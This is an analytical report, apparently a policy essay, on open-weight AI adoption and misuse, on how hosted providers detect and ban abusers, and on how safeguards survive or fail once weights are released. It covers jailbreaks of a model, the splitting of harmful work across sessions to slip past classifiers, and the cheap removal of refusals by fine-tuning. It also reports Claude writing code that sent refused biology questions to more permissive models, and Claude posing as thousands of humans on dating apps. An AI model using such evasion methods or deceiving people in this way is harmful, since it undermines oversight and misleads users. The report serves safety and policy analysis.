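Robotics is the clearest example of growth in a new field. Hugging Face counted 1,145 robotics datasets on its site in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025. Robotics became the largest category of dataset, followed by text generation with about 5,000. The robotics datasets cover household tasks, driving and much else. One, RoboMIND, contains more than 107,000 recorded movements across 479 tasks and several kinds of robot.

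Datasets are used to train robots, and a team can upload dozens without ever putting a robot to work. Hugging Face also contributes directly to this growth. It publishes LeRobot, a popular set of free robotics tools, and it bought the robot maker Pollen Robotics. The increase shows that many people want to experiment with robots and now have somewhere to share the results, but it is much weaker evidence that robots are doing new jobs.

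Individual projects are more persuasive, because some of them depend on having the model's weights. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava plants by pointing a phone at a leaf. The model runs on the phone, so it works without a signal, which no hosted model could do. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A foreign company might offer Māori speech recognition, but the broadcaster would then depend on its terms.

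Tech.eu reports that researchers in Lausanne built an open medical model with the Red Cross and adapted it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines. Clinical trials are in preparation in Switzerland and Tanzania. A hosted model could answer many of the same medical questions, so the open model mostly adds control over how it behaves and who runs it.

These cases are good evidence that wide access makes some additional uses possible, but they don't show how common such uses are, because Mozilla chose examples that support its case for open models. A low share of traffic doesn't prove that new uses are rare either, since a plant-disease app with a few thousand users would barely register in a count of downloads or tokens, however much it mattered to the farmers.

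### A few models receive most of the downloads

The main evidence against a wide range of uses is that downloads are heavily concentrated in a small minority of models. Hugging Face's spring report says that the top 200 models, about 0.01% of the total, receive 49.6% of all downloads. This appears to misstate a result from Longpre and colleagues, who listed the 200 most popular models in each of 265 weeks. The 2,875 models that appeared on at least one of these lists accounted for 49.6% of downloads. They make up about 0.15% of the models on the site, so downloads are still extremely concentrated, but the group is about 14 times as large as the one in the spring report.

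Hugging Face's summer report, published on 14 August 2026, gives newer figures. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the number of public models on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year. Of these, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% received 99.2% of all downloads. The spring report put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at about half. Half a million new models cannot account for that jump, so the two reports must count differently.

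Even 1.5% of 2.96 million models is about 44,000, enough to allow plenty of variety. Unpopular models can also add variety, just as a video site covers more subjects than a television channel even though most of its videos have few viewers. The millions of unpopular models may include many specialised tools that a dozen people rely on, as well as many abandoned experiments, and download counts do not show which are which.

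Most downloads are of small models. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights received 83% of all historical downloads, and those with more than 100 billion received 1%. Many of the small models classify or search text and cannot hold a conversation. Only a small share of the billions of downloads that Hugging Face reports are of systems like Kimi K3.

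Concentration is also high among the models that people build on. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. Qwen's share of new fine-tuned versions and other adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's models fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Qwen's share alone puts the HHI for these adaptations at 0.69², or at least 0.48 when other developers are included, in February 2026. By March, people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times, about twice as often as Meta's Llama.

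People can depend on one family of models and still use it in a wide range of ways. One Qwen derivative might summarise court judgments and another might play a character in a game. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. The number of derivatives alone is not evidence of variety, because thousands of them may do nearly the same thing.

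The types of derivative give slight evidence of whether uses have become more varied. A separate Hugging Face dataset lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives. About 7% are quantised copies, which add no new ability, and about 70% are adapters, small add-on files that adjust how a model behaves. For Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, the dataset lists 38,823 derivatives of 17 original models, and 97% of them are adapters. Longpre and colleagues describe adapters for image models as largely a matter of artistic style. These adapters have made the pictures people produce more varied, but whether each style counts as a new use depends on how narrowly one defines a use.

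The totals also depend on who counts. The summer report found 151,448 Qwen derivatives, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in the same month (Fortune, 2026). Neither number includes unpublished derivatives.

### Whether access is the cause

Downloads would be an unreliable measure of use even if everyone counted them the same way. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once, copy it to its own machines and serve it to any number of customers. An automated test, meanwhile, may download the same small model every day without serving any users. They still find that downloads and OpenRouter traffic show the same broad trends, notably the rise of Chinese models. That agreement supports claims about which models are popular, but it does not make either source a good measure of what people do with those models.

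The link between downloads and human choices is weakening further. Hugging Face has recorded tens of millions of requests from coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision. These agents search for models, upload datasets and start training runs. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code made about 24% of the requests that Hugging Face could attribute to an agent. Some of the variety on the site may therefore come from people who use a closed model to find and adapt open ones.

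It is even harder to show that access caused any of the diversification. From 2022 to 2026, developers published more weights, but models also improved rapidly, prices fell and hosted products reached a very large number of people. Each of these changes would have produced new uses by itself. For example, programming grew quickly on OpenRouter in 2025, and Claude accounted for more than 60% of customers' spending on programming there for most of the period.

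The release of Stable Diffusion is perhaps the closest thing to a natural experiment. Diffusion models, the type of image generator it belongs to, went from under 1% of Hugging Face downloads to 20% within about a year of the release, and people outside the large companies did much of the subsequent work. The change was fast enough that publishing the weights likely mattered. But hosted image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 also became popular in 2022, so many people would have started making pictures with AI anyway. The release probably affected who could modify an image generator, and which subjects and styles were possible, more than whether people used one.

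A stronger test would track how people use a single model before and after its developer publishes the weights. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 would suit this because the company offered it as a hosted model first. Researchers could classify requests from both periods, compare them with requests to a similar model that stayed closed, and estimate how many new kinds of use the release added. They would need hosts to share their records, and they would miss everyone who ran GLM-5.3 on their own machines.

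## What the provider of a hosted model can see and stop

A company that hosts its own model keeps the kind of records that a study of GLM-5.3's users would need, and also uses them for enforcement. Enforcement has six steps, though few conversations go through all of them.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and identity checks | Email address, payment details, network location, sometimes an identity document | An account that the provider can watch, restrict or close |
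| Automated classifiers | Requests and answers, during the conversation | An answer, a refusal or a switch to a weaker model, and sometimes an alert |
| Summaries of use | A large sample of conversations | Groups of similar conversations, with a title and size for each |
| Human investigation | Alerts, suspicious groups, outside tips and account records | A judgement about what is going on and which accounts belong together |
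| Bans | The accounts that investigators or automatic rules pick out | Closed accounts and new rules for the classifiers |
| Reports to others | Findings, illegal images and account details | Leads for police, child-protection bodies and other AI companies |

### Accounts and classifiers

The provider sees a customer's email address, payment details and network address. The network address helps it keep out users in countries it does not serve, but people can fake all three. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around the company's ban on users in China.

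Anthropic asks some users for stronger proof of identity. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can require this when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail verification.

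Classifiers are smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's hacking classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful and those that could serve either attack or defence. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Somebody who finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, will then often reach only the harmless material in the margin. The margin also means that honest programmers get more refusals. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

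### Ten thousand false alerts a day

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts when it is looking for something rare. Take an invented provider that handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alerts: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

On a typical day the provider gets 9 or 10 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so an alert has roughly a 1 in 1,050 chance of being true. At five minutes each, reviewing them all takes more than 100 people working eight-hour days. To bring false alerts down to the number of true ones, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million.

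A second, slower model can reread only the flagged conversations. If it keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 9 true and 100 false alerts remain, which one or two people can read in a day. This estimate assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, but both might well wrongly flag a vaccine researcher's question about a dangerous virus.

The provider can also count alerts by account. If false alerts fell at random, an honest customer with 20 conversations a month would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting two or more, whereas somebody with 20 harmful conversations would set off nearly 20 alerts. In practice, false alerts are not random. A security researcher may trip the hacking classifier every day, which is one reason to have a person review an account before closing it.

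Many alerts need no reviewer. If the only consequence of an alert is an answer from a weaker model, 10,000 false alerts will annoy users but not lock anyone out, so the provider can save its reviewers for bans and police reports.

None of this recovers what the classifier missed. People who know about classifiers often break a harmful project into pieces that look harmless. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an Iranian user who was building spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the work over small, separate sessions.

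### Clio and later summaries of use

A provider can find misuse that no single conversation reveals by analyzing many conversations together. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this at Anthropic without staff reading the raw text.

Clio first uses a model to extract some features of each conversation, such as its topic, language and length. It converts the topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then groups the conversations by assigning each one to the nearest of several centre points, moving each centre to the average of its group, and repeating until the groups stop changing. Another model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary, and Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

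In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, the hypothetical provider could summarise a day's traffic for about $4,900.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that was using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. A request for an article full of keywords isn't suspicious unless many accounts make it. The provider still has to trace the grouped requests back to the accounts that sent them before it can ban those accounts.

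To protect privacy, Clio instructs its models to leave out personal details and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A final model removes summaries that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the resulting groups. However, dropping small groups also removes the lone user with an unusual and dangerous project, so Clio is much better suited to finding spam networks than to finding one scientist who is altering a virus.

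Anthropic has since used Clio for economic research. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) matched millions of Claude conversations to a standard list of the tasks people do at work. Other researchers have examined the privacy protections, which Tamkin and colleagues had tested but could not prove. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's summaries. *Urania* (2025) presents the first system of this kind with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result only slightly. The system achieves this partly by using only keywords that several conversations share. This suits publishing statistics, but summaries that hardly depend on any one conversation can't alert a provider to a single harmful conversation.

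### Investigation, bans and reports

Human investigators work from patterns across accounts. In one of the two Chinese cases, OpenAI's investigators noticed that users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, used terms typical of the public security system and asked for large batches of short comments. They then found matching posts on X. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably served the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but it could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

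Looking at one account at a time can be misleading. When Anthropic investigated a small Russian team building software for a swarm of attack drones, it linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number appealed. These figures may mean most bans were correct, but spammers with throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, and some people banned by mistake probably go to a competitor instead. The number of bans is also a poor measure of dangerous use, because Anthropic bans people for being under 18 or signing up from an unsupported country as well as for misuse.

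Reporting misuse to outside organizations can have effects that a ban cannot, such as reaching the person behind the account. In the same six months, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Some of this material is easy to detect because software can compare an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A suspected weapons project takes far more judgement, and the provider must decide what to hand over and to whom.

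### Biological research in the September 2026 report

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes the five cases mentioned earlier, in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries and did not claim that they intended harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project, at a military research institute, was meant to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed governments and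 other AI companies. The operator was back within days and then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change.

In the second case, a safeguard limited the help a researcher got but did not end it. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block such work, so all of it took place on two older and weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these two models provided mainly clerical help with data, planning and writing.

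In the other three cases, the classifiers mostly let the work through. In about an hour, one user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The proposal was to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins with stated medical aims. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

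Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, described the cases as involving "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. His description goes further than Anthropic's own claims. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are stronger evidence that state-linked scientists want to use Claude and can get access to it than that Claude has brought a biological weapon closer.

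### What OpenAI found, and what nobody can count

OpenAI's newest threat report, from 8 October 2026, describes two propaganda operations. In the larger one, Russian operators ran a fake research centre for Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that politicians in several countries probably commented publicly as a result, which had not happened with any operation OpenAI had disrupted before. In the other, Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to real news outlets under invented names. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI passed information on both operations to the authorities.

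OpenAI could read the Russian operators' internal reports because the operators had used ChatGPT to write them. The reports were an unreliable guide to what the operation had done. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them, and CNA notes that OpenAI could not confirm all their claims.

Outsiders can sometimes check facts that the provider cannot see. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting another fake think tank, the Burke Institute. Fortune (2026) contacted an author listed on the institute's website, who had not known that the site was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed.

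The published cases give little idea of typical misuse, because the companies choose which ones to publish and Anthropic describes its own as unusually notable. They also do not show how much misuse went undetected. Nobody knows how much misuse occurs in total, so a provider cannot calculate the share it catches. It can plant test conversations and count how many its systems flag, but this tests only for the kinds of misuse it has thought of. If the number of bans doubles, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved.

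### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A provider's strongest power is to withdraw a model from everyone. Anthropic had to do this three days after it released one underlying model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

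Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers raised the issue with US officials.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for every customer but kept its other models available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use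 of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic complied but objected. In a statement that evening, it said the letter gave no details of the security concern and argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model already deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process for doing so set out in statute.

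Later tests gave this objection some support. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these findings are right, the bypass added very little risk. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a jailbreak that exposes something minor could still lead to one that exposes more. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

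The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale is based on how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

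Anthropic could therefore cut everyone off within hours, but it could not cut off only the people the government had named. In addition to the lost weeks, the shutdown left security chiefs around the world wary of depending on hosted models that could vanish from the market, according to a manager at the software security company Black Duck quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

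On 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned, a new Anthropic privacy policy formalised identity checks for users of its free, Pro and Max plans. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that selective checks had begun in April, so they were not simply a response to the directive.

Identity checks would only partly have solved the problem in June. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which generally do not prove citizenship, and even a passport check would cover only the account holder. Greenberg Traurig points out that the directive could extend to foreign employees who reached the models through a company's internal tools or automated agents. To comply without a full shutdown, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to sort their staff and users by nationality.

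### Where the provider's view runs out

Resellers are a common way to hide from a provider. The poxvirus application came through an account that looked like one user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic could see the messages, but counting alerts by account works badly when many people share one. Banning the account also cuts off every customer at once, and each can look for another reseller. After Anthropic banned the first group of nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's distillation campaign, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

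Criminals can also use somebody else's account. The September report describes hackers who stole a company's key for an AI programming interface and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such requests appear to the provider to come from a legitimate business that may have been a customer for years.

When another company builds a product on the interface, the provider may receive every message and still miss the harm. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, which told customers that everyone they met was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companionship app. The false advertising and the message charges were in the apps, which Claude's classifiers could not monitor.

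Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their conversations. A classifier may still be able to block a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot read past messages. The chikungunya platform exploited this, and its users continued to reach Claude through such services after the bans. Clio's published analysis also left out business customers. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledges that this has hurt it with customers.

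A provider also sees only the part of a project that uses its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind such operations may use different models at different stages. The dating studio, for instance, used Claude for conversation and other companies' models to edit pictures and suggest replies. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies, and such sharing may be the only way for any of them to see the whole scheme.

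Software built with a hosted model can sometimes run without the provider. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for the state intelligence service to monitor the country's roughly 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on the agency's premises with a local model. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped further design work with Claude, but the surveillance system kept running.

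### Trusted access and its costs

Anthropic concluded from the poxvirus and toxin cases that classifiers alone cannot make advanced biology capabilities safe to offer. A vaccine researcher and a weapons developer may ask the same question, so no classifier setting will allow one and block the other. The company now judges that it can provide these capabilities safely only through trusted-access programmes, in which it vets users before giving them a model with fewer restrictions.

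Project Glasswing already works this way for cybersecurity. The US government sought a similar arrangement when it asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Vetting makes false alerts less disruptive. Once most legitimate virologists have joined a programme, the provider can block risky virology for everyone else without interrupting much useful work. Vetting also makes members easier to hold responsible, since the provider knows their names and employers and can end their access individually.

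But an identity check doesn't show what people intend to do. Some of the scientists in the September report who held credible institutional posts might pass one. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where thousands of researchers worked on biological weapons and most believed their research was basic or defensive. A programme that vets users would therefore need to judge the institution and the project as well as the individual, and keep enough data to notice if the work changes.

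Users give up some privacy for this. For identity checks on Claude, a company called Persona collects the documents and selfies and creates a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data. Anthropic does not copy the images but can view the records, for example during an appeal. TechRadar found some users worried that the companies would keep their data for other purposes, which Anthropic denies. Anthropic's age check is less intrusive. Another company, Yoti, checks whether the user is an adult, deletes the documents and returns only a pass or a fail. That is enough to enforce an age limit, but the provider cannot use it to recognise a banned person who returns with a new account.

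Some people cannot pass the identity checks. Anthropic rejects digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs and student cards, and requires applicants to have a phone with a camera. A programme that relies on institutions could also shut out a capable researcher who has no employer, or whose university is in a country the provider does not serve. When Mythos 5 returned in June, only US organisations got access at first, and Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait.

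The company also decides which organisations to trust. ITPro later reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release.

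## What happens to a model's safeguards after its weights are released

Anthropic switched off Fable 5, but a company cannot do that to copies of a model that people have downloaded. It can, however, add safeguards before release. How long these safeguards last depends mainly on whether they are separate software, trained behaviour or gaps in the model's knowledge.

| Safeguard | How it works | What happens after release |
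|---|---|---|
| External filter | Separate software checks requests and answers | Anyone who runs the weights can leave it out |
| Trained refusal | Fine-tuning teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Other people can remove it with modest effort |
| Missing knowledge | The developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data | It withstands much more fine-tuning, but users can supply the information themselves |

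### Filters and refusals

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss model card* warns that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests. It also says companies may need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

A bank that uses gpt-oss to answer customers has good reason to install a filter, but a fraudster running the same weights does not. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such filters worth releasing alongside a model, even though anyone with the weights can trivially disable them.

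Refusals are part of the weights, so a user cannot simply leave them out. But developers usually add them late in training, which changes how the model responds without erasing much of what it learned earlier. Further training can therefore undo them cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* estimates that this takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing.

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

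*Guardrails Under Test*, an August 2026 article on a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, notes that removing a model's refusals can also remove some of its ability, and that removal is harder in larger models. Somebody has nevertheless removed the refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. When the article came out, nobody had publicly established whether removal would be any harder in the newest and largest models, such as Kimi K3.

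Özcan and colleagues point out that people can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, through fine-tuning that looks harmless, and that standard tests often miss the change. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts might never ask it a dangerous question, and so never notice. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk, because organisations may reuse fine-tuned models from public repositories without repeating the original safety training.

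### How common models without refusals are

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models under one common label for models whose refusals have been removed, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 under three such labels in July, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

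Some earlier totals are higher. Casper (2025) estimated about 7,000 in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a September 2025 study, examined 8,608 repositories in its search for modified models. These sources searched in different ways, so only WXXI News' two figures, which use the same label, are good evidence of growth. Even 6,500 models would be about 0.2% of those on the site last summer.

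The share of models that have had their safeguards removed does not show how many people use them. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, or about 3,700 times each on average. The maker has an interest in making the tool look popular, and some of the downloads probably came from automated software. Still, most models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so demand for these models appears to be real.

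People run many of these models privately, so the evidence about how they use them is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News reports that some people use them to make pornography, and that a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. Security researchers use such models to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots.

The toolmaker compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. On this view, restrictions would leave only the powerful with unrestricted models. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, worries more about models encouraging violence than about the information they provide. Some modified models respond enthusiastically to violent plans, which could push an isolated person further toward violence.

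### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals would not reveal the method. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for technical terms from a list, such as names connected with dangerous pathogens. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which left about 92% of the main training text in place. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, could then check the rest and keep those about ordinary biology. The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

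The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the second check and removed every document the word list caught, which was about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. They trained another model with the same main stage but used the second check in the final stage, which reduced removals there to about 5%.

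O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with harmless questions on subjects related to biological weapons, taken from a public test called WMDP-Bio. Each question has four options, so guessing should give 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second, harder version, the model had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing the options.

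The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of biology papers in about 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights). The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after the main stage of training.

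The difference was even greater with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading safeguard, but didn't change the filtered models' scores. A company could therefore adapt a filtered model to its own work with less risk of accidentally weakening the protection that filtering provides.

The cost of computing power is unlikely to stop an attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $136 at a rental price of $4 per chip-hour. Good data may be a larger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. They acknowledge that the amount of data an attacker would need is still poorly understood.

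The models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and not trained as chatbots. The experiment is strong evidence that filtering can keep specific facts out of a model, but it is much less certain whether filtering would protect a model as capable as Kimi K3.

### Supplying the missing knowledge from outside

A user can also get around a gap in a model's knowledge without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested each model with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A user could likewise give a filtered model a textbook or connect it to a search engine.

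O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds less danger in this situation because the person could have read the same source directly. But finding and understanding the right source is often the hard part. Human experts search their own subjects better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that models may also search better in subjects they know. If so, a filtered model would still help a novice less than an unfiltered one would, though Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

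Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic or generally harmful text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues think the difference arises because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a bad request, whereas scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a developer can remove. Kawin Ethayarajh, of the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model that has never seen dangerous material may fail to recognise a malicious user.

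### Why filtering seemed to fail on gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

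The two results are compatible because the filters differed so much. If a developer drops half of 40 documents that describe the same laboratory technique, the model can still learn it from the other 20. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all such documents, and accepted losing many harmless ones too. Gpt-oss is also a much larger model, and larger models may need stricter filtering because they can learn more from fewer examples.

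Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but depends on the details, which developers rarely publish. O'Brien and Casper also led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so this is not an independent assessment of their method. Wallace and colleagues found that halving the biology data made little difference, which they take as a hopeful sign that an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it.

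### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering requires a developer to plan ahead, and to retrain the model if the filter fails. Other defences can be applied to a model that already has the knowledge.

Circuit breaking is one such safeguard. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The developer collects examples of harmless and dangerous text, then trains small add-ons to the model that keep the activations for harmless text the same but push those for dangerous text in an unrelated direction. The dangerous knowledge may remain in the weights, but the model can no longer use it properly.

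Another approach is to simulate the attack during training. The developer fine-tunes the model toward harmful behaviour, measures how it changes, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack works less well. This may protect against attacks similar to the simulated ones but not against others.

Researchers who invent such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attack them, according to Casper and colleagues, even the best fail after several hundred steps. Part of this gap comes from the units. At 16 examples per step, the rate in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. But several hundred steps are still very few, and an attack of that size may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Defences that last longer often make the model less fluent or less knowledgeable, which is also one of the criticisms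 in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

*TamperBench* (2026) tries to make these comparisons fairer. It tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of attack. It tries many settings for each attack on each model, because a defence might otherwise look strong only because the attacker chose poor settings. According to Stephen Casper's page at the research organisation FAR.AI, a method called Triplet is the strongest of the defences applied after the main stage of training.

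Combining methods helps against some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering alone did not stop models from using dangerous information in an abstract supplied to them, but adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using it. No combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

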